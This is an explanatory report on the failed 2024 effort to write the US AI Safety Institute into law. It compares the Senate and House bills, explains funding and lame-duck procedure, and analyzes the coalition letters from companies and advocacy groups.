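# The 2024 campaign to write the US AI Safety Institute into law

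## The institute, its missing statute and the last weeks of the 118th Congress

In the second half of 2024, technology companies, trade associations, universities and advocacy groups asked the US Congress to write the AI Safety Institute (AISI) into law. The institute, a small federal body, was already testing advanced AI models and writing guidance for their developers, but no statute established it. The campaigners wanted one before a new Congress and a new President took office in January 2025. Committees in both chambers approved bills to establish the institute, and the bills' backers tried to attach the text to the annual defense bill and then to a year-end spending bill. Neither included the text, and both AISI bills died when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

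Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Senate bill, S. 4178, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, on 18 April 2024. Their cosponsors came to include Chuck Schumer, the majority leader. The House bill, H.R. 9497, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, came from two Californians, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, who together chaired the House AI task force. In February 2025, Baksh (2025) reported in *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST* that Obernolte would try again. The institute has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025.

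### What the institute did in 2024

The AISI sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than a century and has no regulatory role. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director, as NIST announced in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Kelly came from the White House, where by her own account she had been a driving force behind President Biden's executive order on AI. In an interview on 31 July 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, she divided the institute's work into testing, guidance and research. CSIS published the transcript as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024).

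Testing meant examining a new model for dangerous capabilities, ideally before its public release, and the institute could do this only if the developer provided access. On 29 August 2024, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release, and it planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reported that the institute had completed one such test before a model's release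 by the autumn.

The institute's guidance was voluntary too. In late July it published a draft on how developers should keep people from deliberately misusing their models, for instance to mount cyberattacks or make chemical or biological weapons. The draft had seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, and the public had 45 days to comment. Kelly's interviewer, Gregory Allen, suggested that such a document could matter without the force of law if, for example, a bank's chief technology officer read it and asked Google or Microsoft whether they followed it before buying their model. Kelly agreed that this was the idea.

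Research was the less obvious part of the institute's job. Kelly argued that nobody, including the developers, could yet explain why models produced some of their outputs or which safeguards worked best, so guidance written without research would soon be out of date. For that reason, she had hired as head of safety Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. A consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organizations supplied outside expertise. The institute had also signed an agreement with the UK AI Safety Institute in April 2024, and the two governments had since run several joint testing exercises, according to the British institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*.

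The institute could not compel a company to submit a model, block or delay its release, or fine anybody for ignoring its advice. "We're not a regulatory organization," Kelly told Allen. Communications Daily reported in *AI Safety Institute 'Cultivating Environment of Safety'* (2024) that the institute could only encourage developers to share what they had "under the hood".

The federal government claimed one binding power over developers at the time, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, a part of the Commerce Department separate from the institute, was in charge of it. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to have the department require reports from companies that were training very large models, including the results of their own safety tests. The initial threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, about ten times what had gone into the biggest models then on the market.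 Kelly's staff worked closely with the bureau but did not share its authority. The Senate bill as introduced would not have changed this. Its title on the institute began with the word "voluntary", and the evaluations it described relied on information that was public or that companies chose to provide.

### Where the institute came from

The institute's name never appears in the full text of the executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023, printed in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order therefore does not support the press accounts that commonly trace the institute to it. *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, a NOTUS article from the last weeks of the Congress, for example, says Biden created the institute "by an executive order".

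Section 4.1(a) of the order gave NIST a list of jobs but did not require a new organization to do them. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, had 270 days to produce guidelines for developing safe AI systems, including supplements on generative AI to NIST's existing risk framework and its framework for secure software. The section also called for an initiative on how to evaluate AI capabilities that could cause harm, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also required procedures for red-teaming, which is testing a system by attacking it, and environments in which to run such tests. The order did set up an "Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board", but this was an advisory committee to the Secretary of Homeland Security and separate from the institute.

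The institute came from the Commerce Department, which announced it on 1 November 2023, two days after the order was signed. *At the Direction of President Biden ...* (2023), the department's press release, presented it as a way to support the responsibilities that the order had assigned to Commerce. The headline credits the President, and there is no reason to doubt that the White House wanted the institute, but NIST's later wording, that the institute "was established following" the order, is more careful. It is easy to see why people might think the order created the institute, because the institute took over much of the work the order had assigned. When Allen asked Kelly what the order had directed the AISI to do, she answered with the guidance that NIST and the institute had just published to meet the 270-day deadline.

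The distinction matters because Donald Trump had campaigned on revoking the order. If the order did not create the institute, revoking it would not by itself abolish the institute. But a Secretary of Commerce had set up the institute by administrative decision, and a later Secretary could shrink or close it the same way, without asking Congress, whatever happened to the order. The Center for AI Policy, in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, based its case for a statute partly on this danger. The center was an advocacy group that wanted the bill passed, but it described the institute's origin more accurately than the press did. In late October 2024 Biden did name the institute in a national security memorandum, which put it at the center of the government's testing of advanced models. This gave the institute more standing inside the government, but the memorandum was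 still executive action that the next President could withdraw.

### Authorization and appropriation

The campaigners wanted Congress to "authorize" or "codify" the institute, and the two words mean the same thing here. An authorization is a statute that establishes a body or programme and sets its duties. It may also permit spending up to some amount, but it supplies no money. The money comes from an appropriation, a separate law that Congress is supposed to pass every year, and a body can have either law without the other.

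In March 2024 Congress appropriated $10 million to run the institute, although no statute had established it or authorized the funding. The House bill would have authorized another $10 million for NIST to set up a center that would do the institute's work under a new name. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, found in *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) that passing the bill would not affect direct spending. If it had become law and Congress had then appropriated nothing, the center would have had a legal mandate but no money. The first line of a later bill to establish CAISI requires NIST's director to set up the center "subject to the availability of appropriations".

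Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House task force, told NOTUS, "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise." The British institute had a budget of about £50 million a year, by Allen's figure, several times the American institute's, and neither bill would have closed the gap. But an authorization can fix a duty in law even without money. A Secretary who wanted to get rid of an institute established by statute would need Congress to repeal or amend the statute, or at least to stop funding the institute.

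The institute was not unusual among federal AI programmes in starting work before it had a statute. In September 2024 the House Science Committee took up the House bill along with eight other AI bills. The Tech Policy Press transcript of the meeting shows that one of these would have authorized the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a scheme to give researchers computing power and data, which had been running as a pilot since January.

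### How a bill passes in December

Americans elect a new Congress in early November, but its members do not take their seats until January. During the lame-duck session in between, the outgoing members continue to legislate, including those who have just lost or are about to retire. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by the end of the session expires, and its sponsors have to start over by reintroducing it in the new Congress.

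Congress doesn't have time to pass every bill separately in the last weeks of a Congress, so many measures pass as part of other bills. Members compete to attach smaller measures to a must-pass bill, one whose failure congressional leaders will not accept. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy bill, is the usual choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* records that the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law as one division of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021. The other candidate in December 2024 was a continuing resolution (CR), a stopgap law that keeps the government funded when Congress is late with the regular appropriations.

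A bill can also pass alone. The Senate can do this quickly by unanimous consent, in which a senator asks the chamber to pass the bill and it passes if nobody objects. If a senator objects, the leadership can still use ordinary procedure, but that can take days of floor time and usually requires sixty votes to end debate.

Senators seldom have to object to a bill aloud, because they can tell their party leader in advance that they intend to, which is called placing a hold. The leader can still bring the bill up, but doing so takes floor time. In December, with the defense bill and government funding still unfinished, leaders rarely use that time for a small bill. A bill with supporters in both parties and no organized majority against it can therefore fail to get a vote.

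The institute's supporters still had some grounds for hope. Axios reported on election day that Schumer and Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson were negotiating a lame-duck AI package that could include research bills, and a source told the outlet that the talks were going well. Some weeks later, Obernolte was "highly confident" that at least part of his bill would move, through the NDAA or another route.

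| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2024 | Supporters of the institute send their first joint letter to Congress |
| 11 September 2024 | The House Science Committee approves the House bill |
| 21 October 2024 | Date on the second joint letter, which the organizers release on 22 October |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the presidency; Republicans win the Senate and keep the House |
| 7 December 2024 | Negotiators publish the final NDAA text, without the institute |
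| 17 December 2024 | Congressional leaders publish the first CR, also without it |
| 18 December 2024 | Cantwell formally reports the Senate bill to the full Senate |
| 21 December 2024 | A replacement CR becomes law, again without it |
| 3 January 2025 | The 118th Congress ends, and both bills die |

The Senate bill did not reach the calendar of measures ready for the floor until 18 December, eleven days after the NDAA text came out and sixteen days before the Congress ended. The Congressional Budget Office sent over its estimate for the House bill the same day. The Senate could have taken up its bill earlier by unanimous consent if no senator had objected. Otherwise, supporters depended almost entirely on the leaders' willingness to copy the text into a bill that was already moving through Congress.

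## What the two bills would have changed

Congressional leaders who wanted to include the institute in a larger bill had two texts to choose from. Both would have given NIST a statutory body to evaluate AI, but without the power to order companies to do anything. The bills differed on the body's name, lifespan and funding, and on how other agencies could use the information companies gave it.

### What "authorizing the institute" meant

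The bills' backers talked of codifying the AI Safety Institute, but neither bill's provisions on the institute mentioned that NIST was already running one. Each bill would have required the head of NIST to establish a body, and neither would have transferred the existing institute's staff or agreements to it. NIST would presumably have treated the existing institute, led by Elizabeth Kelly, as the statutory one. The sponsors expected this. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, Cantwell described her bill as codifying an institute that was already operating.

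On 31 July 2024, the Commerce Committee approved a substitute to replace the Senate bill's April text, and the Senate printed it in December. The substitute would have added a section 22B to the law that governs NIST, giving NIST's director 90 days to set up an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute". If Biden had signed it in the last days of the Congress, the deadline would have fallen in late March or early April 2025, and Trump's appointees would have had to meet it. The institute's one-sentence mission was to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems.

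The April text was more generous to the institute, giving it a director who would report to the head of NIST and could hire as many full-time staff as he or she thought fit. The institute's functions would have included regular evaluations of what AI systems can do, with red-teaming where the director saw a need, and guidelines to help agencies track harm caused by AI. The substitute shortened the deadline from a year to 90 days but dropped the director's post, apart from a stray reference to the "Director of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" in a clause about Department of Energy money. It also used milder verbs, with the institute "assessing" systems and "supporting" red-teaming, although the committee promised "rigorous testing" in its announcement that day.

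The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* would have added a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" to a different law, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The center, directed by the head of NIST or a designee, could have evaluated the capabilities and limits of AI systems, researched how to measure their safety, and helped other agencies manage AI risks. These activities were optional, but the bill would have required the head of NIST to support research on reducing AI risks and to assess how people might use AI to threaten economic or national security.

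The House Science Committee amended the bill and approved it by voice vote two days after its introduction. The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) for that committee describes the approved version. Its description matches the introduced text on the center, the consortium, the funding and the hiring power.

In its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, preferred the House bill's broader mission and the Senate bill's more detailed list of things to test. It criticized both bills for approaching testing indirectly, saying the AI Safety Institute needed to be able to run tests itself.

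| | Senate bill, as reported in December | House bill, as introduced in September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Deadline | 90 days after enactment | None; the duty depends on appropriations |
| Main duties | Assess AI systems; support red-teaming; develop test methods, security tools and guidance on synthetic content | Evaluate capabilities and limits; research measurement methods; support agencies on AI risk |
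| Testing before release | No requirement; a separate voluntary programme for vendors | No requirement |
| Power over companies | No new enforcement authority | No new enforcement or regulatory authority; no duty to share data |
| Companies' information | Exempt from public disclosure if the company calls it confidential | No agency may use it to regulate the company that gave it |
| Consortium | Within 180 days; quarterly consultation; yearly reports | No deadline; one report within two years |
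| International work | Coordination with foreign counterparts; alliances on standards, with China excluded on conditions | Work with standards bodies and with organizations among allies and partners |
| NIST's specially hired experts | Up to 30 instead of 15, until the end of 2035 | Limit of 15 unchanged; authority extended from 2027 to 2029 |
| Money authorized | None for the institute | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 |
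| Expiry | None for the institute; seven years for the testbeds | Six years after enactment |
| Other contents | Testbeds, public datasets, prizes, a NIST foundation, a study of regulatory barriers, limits on agency AI policy | Little beyond the center and its consortium |

### Voluntary testing and protected information

Neither bill would have required a model to be tested before release. Like the original Senate bill, the substitute relied on public or volunteered information, and the House bill stated that nothing in it required a company to share data with the center.

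The Senate bill addressed dangerous capabilities most directly in a testbed programme, which was separate from its section on the institute. The head of NIST and the Secretary of Energy would have jointly set up the testbeds, facilities for running controlled tests, within a year. The programme would have given priority to testing whether AI systems could mount cyberattacks on their own or add to chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and the tests would have been run in classified facilities at the national laboratories where necessary. Vendors could have volunteered their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. The Future of Life Institute valued the programme because government testers would not share a developer's conflicts of interest, but it expected participation to be limited because it was voluntary.

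Both bills offered protections to companies that shared information. Under the Senate bill, material that a company labeled confidential would have been exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. Only the company and the institute could have seen it, although NIST could have released aggregated data that did not identify the source. The House bill had no such exemption, but it would have barred all federal, state, local and tribal agencies from regulating a company using information that the company had given NIST for the center's work.

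The Future of Life Institute called the House provision "highly risky". If a company's files revealed an urgent danger, a regulator could not rely on those files to act. Companies can reply that they will volunteer less if their test results can be used in enforcement cases against them, a serious concern for the AI Safety Institute, which had no power to demand information. But the House bar had no exception for emergencies and applied even to local government, a large concession for cooperation that OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to without it. The group also pointed out that the Senate bill's rule had no exception that would let the AI Safety Institute share a company's confidential material with the defense or homeland security departments.

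The figures of 15 and 30 in the staffing provisions are limits on how many critical technical experts NIST, as an agency, may hire outside the normal civil-service process. Neither bill capped the institute's total staff, though the Future of Life Institute read the figures as such a cap and found even 30 "extremely restrictive". Fifteen more of these posts, even shared with the rest of NIST, could still have helped the institute compete with AI companies for researchers.

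### The $10 million

The House bill authorized $10 million to carry out its section on the center, while the Senate bill included no dedicated funding for its institute. NOTUS reported that neither bill included dedicated funding, which is correct for the House bill only if "funding" means an appropriation.

Appropriators could still have provided all, part or none of that sum, and Congress had funded the institute in March 2024 without such an authorization. The authorization covered only fiscal year 2025, which had begun on 1 October 2024. The center was to last six years, but the bill set no funding figure for most of that time.

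The law firm DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024) reports that the House bill caused the only disagreement at a committee meeting on 11 September, partly over money. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, argued that the bill's $10 million authorization was too little when Britain and Canada were spending far more on their institutes, and she proposed deleting it. Deletion could have helped her case for more money, because a low figure in a statute can become the figure that appropriators treat as normal. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, agreed that it underfunded NIST. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman and also a cosponsor, replied that the sum matched the institute's level for fiscal year 2024 and that he did not want to "hand over a blank check". Stevens, who had not suggested another figure, withdrew her amendment.

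Foster's complaint that a bill without "more money" would be "just noise" fits the House bill, because the $10 million in it was what the institute already had. His explanation to NOTUS, that Republicans "never ever" want to sign on to anything that might spend money or look like regulation, is less convincing. At the same meeting, the Republican-led committee approved by voice vote an authorization of $430 million a year for six years for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a computing scheme already running as a pilot. The vote shows that Republicans would put a large sum in an AI bill, though it is weak evidence of what they would have appropriated, because an authorization does not itself spend money.

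The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) lists only one sum for the Senate bill, between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year for a new nonprofit foundation to support NIST. That money would have come out of amounts that an earlier law had authorized for NIST. The foundation could also have raised private donations and passed money on to the agency. The Future of Life Institute worried that AI companies might gain influence over the AI Safety Institute through these donations, and it wanted the bill to state that they would not count against the institute's public budget.

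Under the Senate bill, the Department of Energy's laboratories would have supplied computing power and expertise for the testbeds, and NIST would have had to reimburse them unless it obtained a waiver. The budget office did not estimate how much either bill would lead Congress to spend.

The Senate bill would have required the Secretary of Commerce to maintain an institute but attached no money to it. The House bill authorized a sum but made the duty conditional on Congress providing it. Under the Senate bill, even an unwilling Secretary would have had to maintain an institute, though nothing in the text would have stopped the Secretary from running it with a handful of people.

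### The day after enactment

Under either bill, the institute would still have needed a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. Suppose a developer had agreed to let the institute test whether such a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Both before and after enactment, the institute's staff would tell the developer what they found, the developer would decide what to do about it, and the institute would have no remedy if the developer withdrew access.

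The bills would also have made some smaller changes. The Senate bill would have let developers keep their documents from the public by marking them confidential. The Freedom of Information Act already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, but the agency decides what qualifies. The Senate bill would also have let NIST appoint a sixteenth critical technical expert, which it could not do before. The House bill would have assured developers that no regulator could use their files against them. It would have given NIST nothing immediately, since NIST's existing authority to hire these experts already ran to 2027.

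The larger change would have been to the Secretary of Commerce's power to close the institute by an internal decision. The Senate bill would have removed that power by requiring NIST to have an institute. The House bill would have done the same for six years, provided that Congress appropriated money.

### Making one text out of two

Both chambers have to pass the same text, so Congress had to reconcile the two bills before its leaders could add the institute to a defense or spending bill. The most visible difference was the name. At the House committee meeting, Lofgren said she was "disappointed" that her own bill renamed the institute. She accepted that its mission would stay the same but feared the change would cause confusion at home and abroad, DLA Piper reported. The Future of Life Institute also preferred the Senate name, because other countries called their equivalent bodies AI safety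 institutes. The choice decided whether Congress would put the word "safety" into law. The Commerce Department also dropped the word when it renamed the institute CAISI in 2025.

Other differences were harder to compromise on. The negotiators had to choose between a permanent institute and one that expired after six years, and between a firm duty and one that depended on appropriations. They also had to decide whether to keep the House bill's ban on regulatory use, the Senate bill's exemption from disclosure, or both.

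The bills also differed on China. An amendment that the Future of Life Institute attributes to Budd, a member of the Senate committee, would have kept China out of the standards alliances until the US Trade Representative found that it was meeting its World Trade Organization commitments. Officials would then have had to justify any cooperation to Congress. The Senate bill would also have barred entities controlled by certain foreign governments from using the institute's resources. The House bill had neither restriction. The Future of Life Institute favored the House approach because it thought some technical talks with China about safety might be worthwhile.

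The biggest question was how much of the Senate bill to pass along with the institute. Only about ten of the substitute's roughly 80 pages covered the institute. The rest would have required the White House science office to list 20 datasets for the government to create or improve, established prize competitions on subjects from microelectronics to fentanyl detection, and ordered a study of federal rules that hold back AI. It also included restrictions on agencies' AI policies, which Senator Ted Cruz had added in committee.

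These provisions gave senators who cared little about the institute a reason to support the bill. When Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, helped introduce it, she praised the role of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in her state (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI*). But each addition gave somebody else a reason to object or ask for changes. Copying only the ten pages on the institute would have avoided most of that trouble, but it would have left out the testbeds for dangerous capabilities.

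Both texts needed corrections before they could be copied. The House bill's list of requirements refers to activities "described in paragraph (6)", but the list itself is in paragraph (6) and the activities are in paragraph (5). The Senate bill's section on the institute assigns its duties to "the Director" without defining the term, which almost certainly means the director of NIST.

### The Senate bill reaches the calendar

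The Commerce Committee voted on 31 July to send the Senate bill to the floor, but Cantwell did not formally report it until 18 December. She reported it without the written report in which the committee usually explains a bill to the rest of the Senate. The Senate then placed the bill on its calendar as No. 725.

The paperwork did not have to take four and a half months. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the committee had reported two other AI bills, one on education and one on technical standards, by 1 August. Several other AI bills from the July meeting were, like the institute's, still waiting in early December. The sponsors may have been counting on passing the text as part of another bill, in which case the timing of the report hardly mattered.

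The bill had seven sponsors when the committee approved it, and by December Chuck Schumer and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had joined them. Schumer's support mattered more than an ordinary cosponsor's because, as majority leader, he controlled which bills reached the floor. Rounds signed on only in the last weeks of the Congress. He told NOTUS that the government could not afford to have every agency hire its own AI experts, and that NIST could employ them for everybody. The final list in the U.S. Senate's record has four Democrats, four Republicans and an independent, Kyrsten Sinema.

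Because the bill was on the calendar, Schumer could move to take it up in the ordinary way, without first getting it out of committee. But with sixteen days left, unanimous consent was still the only realistic route. The House would then have had to pass the Senate's text, which had a different name and about 70 more pages, before 3 January. The House bill was no further along. FYI's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), an entry in a science-policy news service's bill tracker, lists eleven cosponsors, eight of them Democrats, and no action after the committee approved the bill in September.

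The late report put the committee's full text into the official record, where members of the next Congress could copy from it.

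## Who campaigned, and what their letters asked for

Two groups led the campaign: Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that lobbies in Washington on AI policy, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association that represents technology companies. Together they organized a letter to two congressional committees in July 2024 and another to the leaders of both chambers in October. After the election, ARI and other groups published lists of AI bills for the lame-duck session, and eleven organizations sent the leaders another letter.

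ARI had already helped to assemble a larger coalition that spring to seek funding for NIST. In April, more than 80 organizations, among them ARI, the Federation of American Scientists, the Center for AI Safety, the software trade association BSA and the consumer group Public Knowledge, asked Congress to grant NIST's full $48 million request for AI-related work in fiscal year 2025, including work at the institute (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). The July letter was the first in which ARI and ITI asked for a statute.

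### The July letter

ARI and ITI sent their letter on 29 July, two days before the Senate Commerce Committee approved Cantwell and Young's bill. They addressed it to the senior members of the two committees that handled NIST legislation: Cantwell and Ted Cruz in the Senate, and Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren in the House. Forty-nine organizations signed. ARI's executive director, Gastfriend (2024), gave the number as "more than 45" in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*, and the Federation of American Scientists (2024) rounded it up to 50 in a statement on why it had signed.

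The signatories urged the committees to "prioritize authorizing" the institute within NIST. They did not name a bill or a budget, and the House bill did not exist yet. Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee nevertheless used the letter to promote her bill. Its press release from the same day, *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*, described the signatories as urging passage of the Cantwell-Young bill. ARI and ITI had timed the letter for the committee's meeting and presumably hoped the bill would pass, but signing the letter did not commit anyone to the bill's prize competitions or public datasets.

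Most of the letter was about business. The signatories argued that many companies were holding back from adopting AI partly because they worried about the risks. They cited a December 2023 survey in which about half of the small-business owners named data privacy or uncertainty over regulation as a barrier. A retailer or manufacturer usually cannot design its own tests for an AI system, so guidelines from NIST would give it something to check a product against. As a precedent, the signatories cited NIST's Privacy Framework, a voluntary guide that some companies credited with setting them apart from competitors.

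The letter's signatories argued for safety on the grounds that customers buy what they trust, and they used the institute's own slogan: "safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation." They did not mention biological weapons or any other catastrophe. To show that industry valued the institute, they quoted praise from two members of its consortium, one of which, ITI, had helped organize the letter.

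### The October letter

ARI and ITI dated their second letter 21 October and released it the next day. By then both committees had approved a bill, so the organizers wrote to the four people who could bring one to the floor or add it to a larger package: Speaker Mike Johnson, House minority leader Hakeem Jeffries, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and Senate minority leader Mitch McConnell.

This time the signatories named both bills and asked the leaders to prioritize enacting legislation to authorize the institute before the end of the 118th Congress. They wrote that the two chambers "must come together on final legislation", but did not say whether they preferred the Senate or House text or how to settle the differences. They asked for "resources" twice without giving a figure. This vagueness made the letter easier to sign, but it left the hardest choices to the leaders' staff, who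 would have had to write the final text in a few weeks.

The October signatories were more specific about the institute's work, and wanted it to focus on research and on testing AI systems before release. The July letter was mainly about guidelines and standards and had not mentioned such testing. Between the two letters, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute early access to their models, and both companies signed the October letter. The signatories did not ask Congress to make testing compulsory.

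The signatories also changed their argument, dropping the July letter's point about hesitant small businesses and concentrating on international competition. They wrote that other countries were setting up their own institutes and that the United States could either lead the joint work or "risk letting other countries write the rules". They added that a statute would make NIST's role in AI safety more certain.

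Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) issued a press release for the letter, *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. In it, ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the authorization "the single most important AI policy lawmakers can pass" that year and said it was easy. ITI's president, Jason Oxman, warned that the country might fall behind in a "global AI race". The release gave the number of signatories as "over 60". The letter has 66 names, which the table sorts by type and compares with July's.

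| Kind of signatory | July | October | Who signed in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 6 | 8 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Other firms, mostly in technology and defense | 14 | 30 | A.Capital, Accenture, AMD, Autodesk, Canva, Cisco, Clarifai, General Dynamics Information Technology, GitHub, GlobalFoundries, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Hugging Face, Indeed, Intel, Intuit, Juniper Networks, Keysight, Leela AI, Lenovo, Lockheed Martin, Micron, Motorola Solutions, Nielsen, Palantir, Palo Alto Networks, Salesforce, Samsung Electronics America, Schneider Electric, SV Angel, Trustible |
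| Trade associations | 3 | 7 | BSA, Consumer Technology Association, Internet Works, ITI, National Retail Federation, Software & Information Industry Association, TechNet |
| Universities and university centers | 5 | 4 | Capitol Technology University, Carnegie Mellon University, Drexel University, Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley |
| AI safety and AI policy groups | 9 | 7 | AI Policy Institute, ARI, Center for AI Policy, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, CivAI, Encode Justice, FAR AI |
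| Other non-profits | 12 | 10 | Common Crawl Foundation, EleutherAI, FAIR Institute, Federation of American Scientists, Inclusive Abundance Action, Institute for Progress, ITIF Center for Data Innovation, Public Knowledge, SeedAI, Thorn |
| Total | 49 | 66 | |

The sorting involves some judgment. EleutherAI trains language models but is a non-profit, and Hugging Face, in the second row, releases its own models and hosts other people's. Microsoft appears twice, once through its subsidiary GitHub.

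### Who joined and who left

Thirty-eight organizations signed both letters, counting the Inclusive Abundance Initiative and Inclusive Abundance Action as one. Another 28 signed only the October letter, and 22 of those were companies. They included Google and Anthropic, chipmakers such as Intel, AMD and Micron, and the defense contractors Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics Information Technology. Four more trade associations joined in October. The other two new signers were SeedAI and Thorn, a group that works against child sexual abuse.

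Companies made up 41 percent of the signatories in July and 58 percent in October. Together with their trade associations, they made up about two thirds of the October list. As the press release said, the coalition ranged from "tech industry giants" to advocates of AI safeguards, but by October companies heavily outnumbered the advocates. Apple, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed neither letter.

Few of the signatories were universities, and their share had shrunk since spring. Ten universities or university centers, including MIT, Johns Hopkins and Duke, signed the April request for money. Five signed in July. The four that signed in October made up 6 percent of the total, and one of them was a single research center. Encode, a non-profit that signed as Encode Justice, later listed UC Berkeley among the academic institutions behind the bill, although only the university's Center for Human-Compatible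 AI had signed.

Civil-rights and consumer organizations also stopped taking part after April. The American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and the Center for Democracy & Technology had all asked for funding for NIST, but none signed either letter calling for a statute. They may have objected to the bills, had other priorities or not been asked to sign.

Eleven July signatories did not sign in October, including the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (a scientific society), the Free Software Foundation, the quantum and AI company SandboxAQ, and the Future of Life Institute. Some of the eleven still supported the legislation. The Future of Life Institute published a detailed criticism of both bills in November, but it also signed a letter that month asking Congress to pass them. The Alliance for Trust in AI also signed in July and November but not in October.

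Some supporters of the bills signed neither letter. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists eleven endorsers of the House bill. Nine of them signed at least one of the letters. The other two were Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, and Humane Intelligence.

### Why critics and companies signed together

Some of the signatories openly disagreed on the larger question of whether the government should regulate AI. In *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy accused Big Tech of lobbying to block all mandatory safeguards. The center had its own lobbyist working on binding rules. ProPublica's *Lobbying Arrangements*, a database of federal lobbying registrations, shows that in early 2024 the center was working on proposals to restrict AI across industries. Yet it signed both letters alongside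 Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

The institute's standards were voluntary, and neither bill would have changed that, so a company could sign a letter without accepting a new duty. The Center for AI Policy could sign and still campaign for mandatory rules, and a federal body that knew how to test AI would be useful if such rules were ever adopted.

Companies also stood to gain a say in what the voluntary standards would contain. The signatories of the July letter made this their first argument, writing that a statute would ensure that companies of all sizes "continue to have a voice". Companies already had a voice through the institute's consortium, which also included non-profits such as the Federation of American Scientists. Both bills would have required a consortium by law.

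The third attraction was a single technical body in the federal government. Companies that bought AI could rely on its guidelines, and companies that sold it would have one office to deal with. Safety groups wanted a tester that did not work for the developer. Public Knowledge and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) each published a short notice about signing the October letter. Public Knowledge's *Letter in Support of AI Safety Institute Authorization* is mostly about research and testing, while SIIA's notice emphasizes innovation, competitiveness and national security.

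Two of the July signatories disagreed about whether the institute's lack of power was a good thing. Encode told Congress that one reason the bill would work was that the institute could not control or restrict the release of AI models. The Future of Life Institute thought the AI Safety Institute's reliance on voluntary cooperation would probably keep it from succeeding in its mission. Encode was writing after the Republican victory and may have chosen its words for a Congress wary of regulation, but its description of the institute was accurate.

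### What the companies wanted

The two joint letters offer little direct evidence that companies supported a voluntary institute to avoid binding rules, though a skeptic could infer that motive from all this. The signatories did not mention state AI laws or legal liability in either letter. They came closest in July, when they wrote that companies were more likely to be able to adopt standards "without being overly burdened" if the companies had helped write them.

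SIIA, which represents nearly 400 companies, wrote its own letter to the same four leaders on 29 October, eight days after the date on the joint letter. *Congressional AI Priorities in the 118th Congress* (2024) was much franker than the joint letter. In it, SIIA's president, Chris Mohr, argued that authorizing the institute was essential to "preempt state legislation" that could bring onerous regulation and liability. He expected California, and possibly other states, to legislate if Congress did not. Neither bill would have overridden state AI laws, so he presumably meant that states would have less reason to pass them once a federal body was in place.

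Mohr also used the institute to argue against the ENFORCE Act, a House bill that would have allowed export licensing for AI models. SIIA opposed the bill, and Mohr asked Congress to first give the institute time to work out a "more nuanced approach". In this case, supporting the institute was a way to delay a binding rule.

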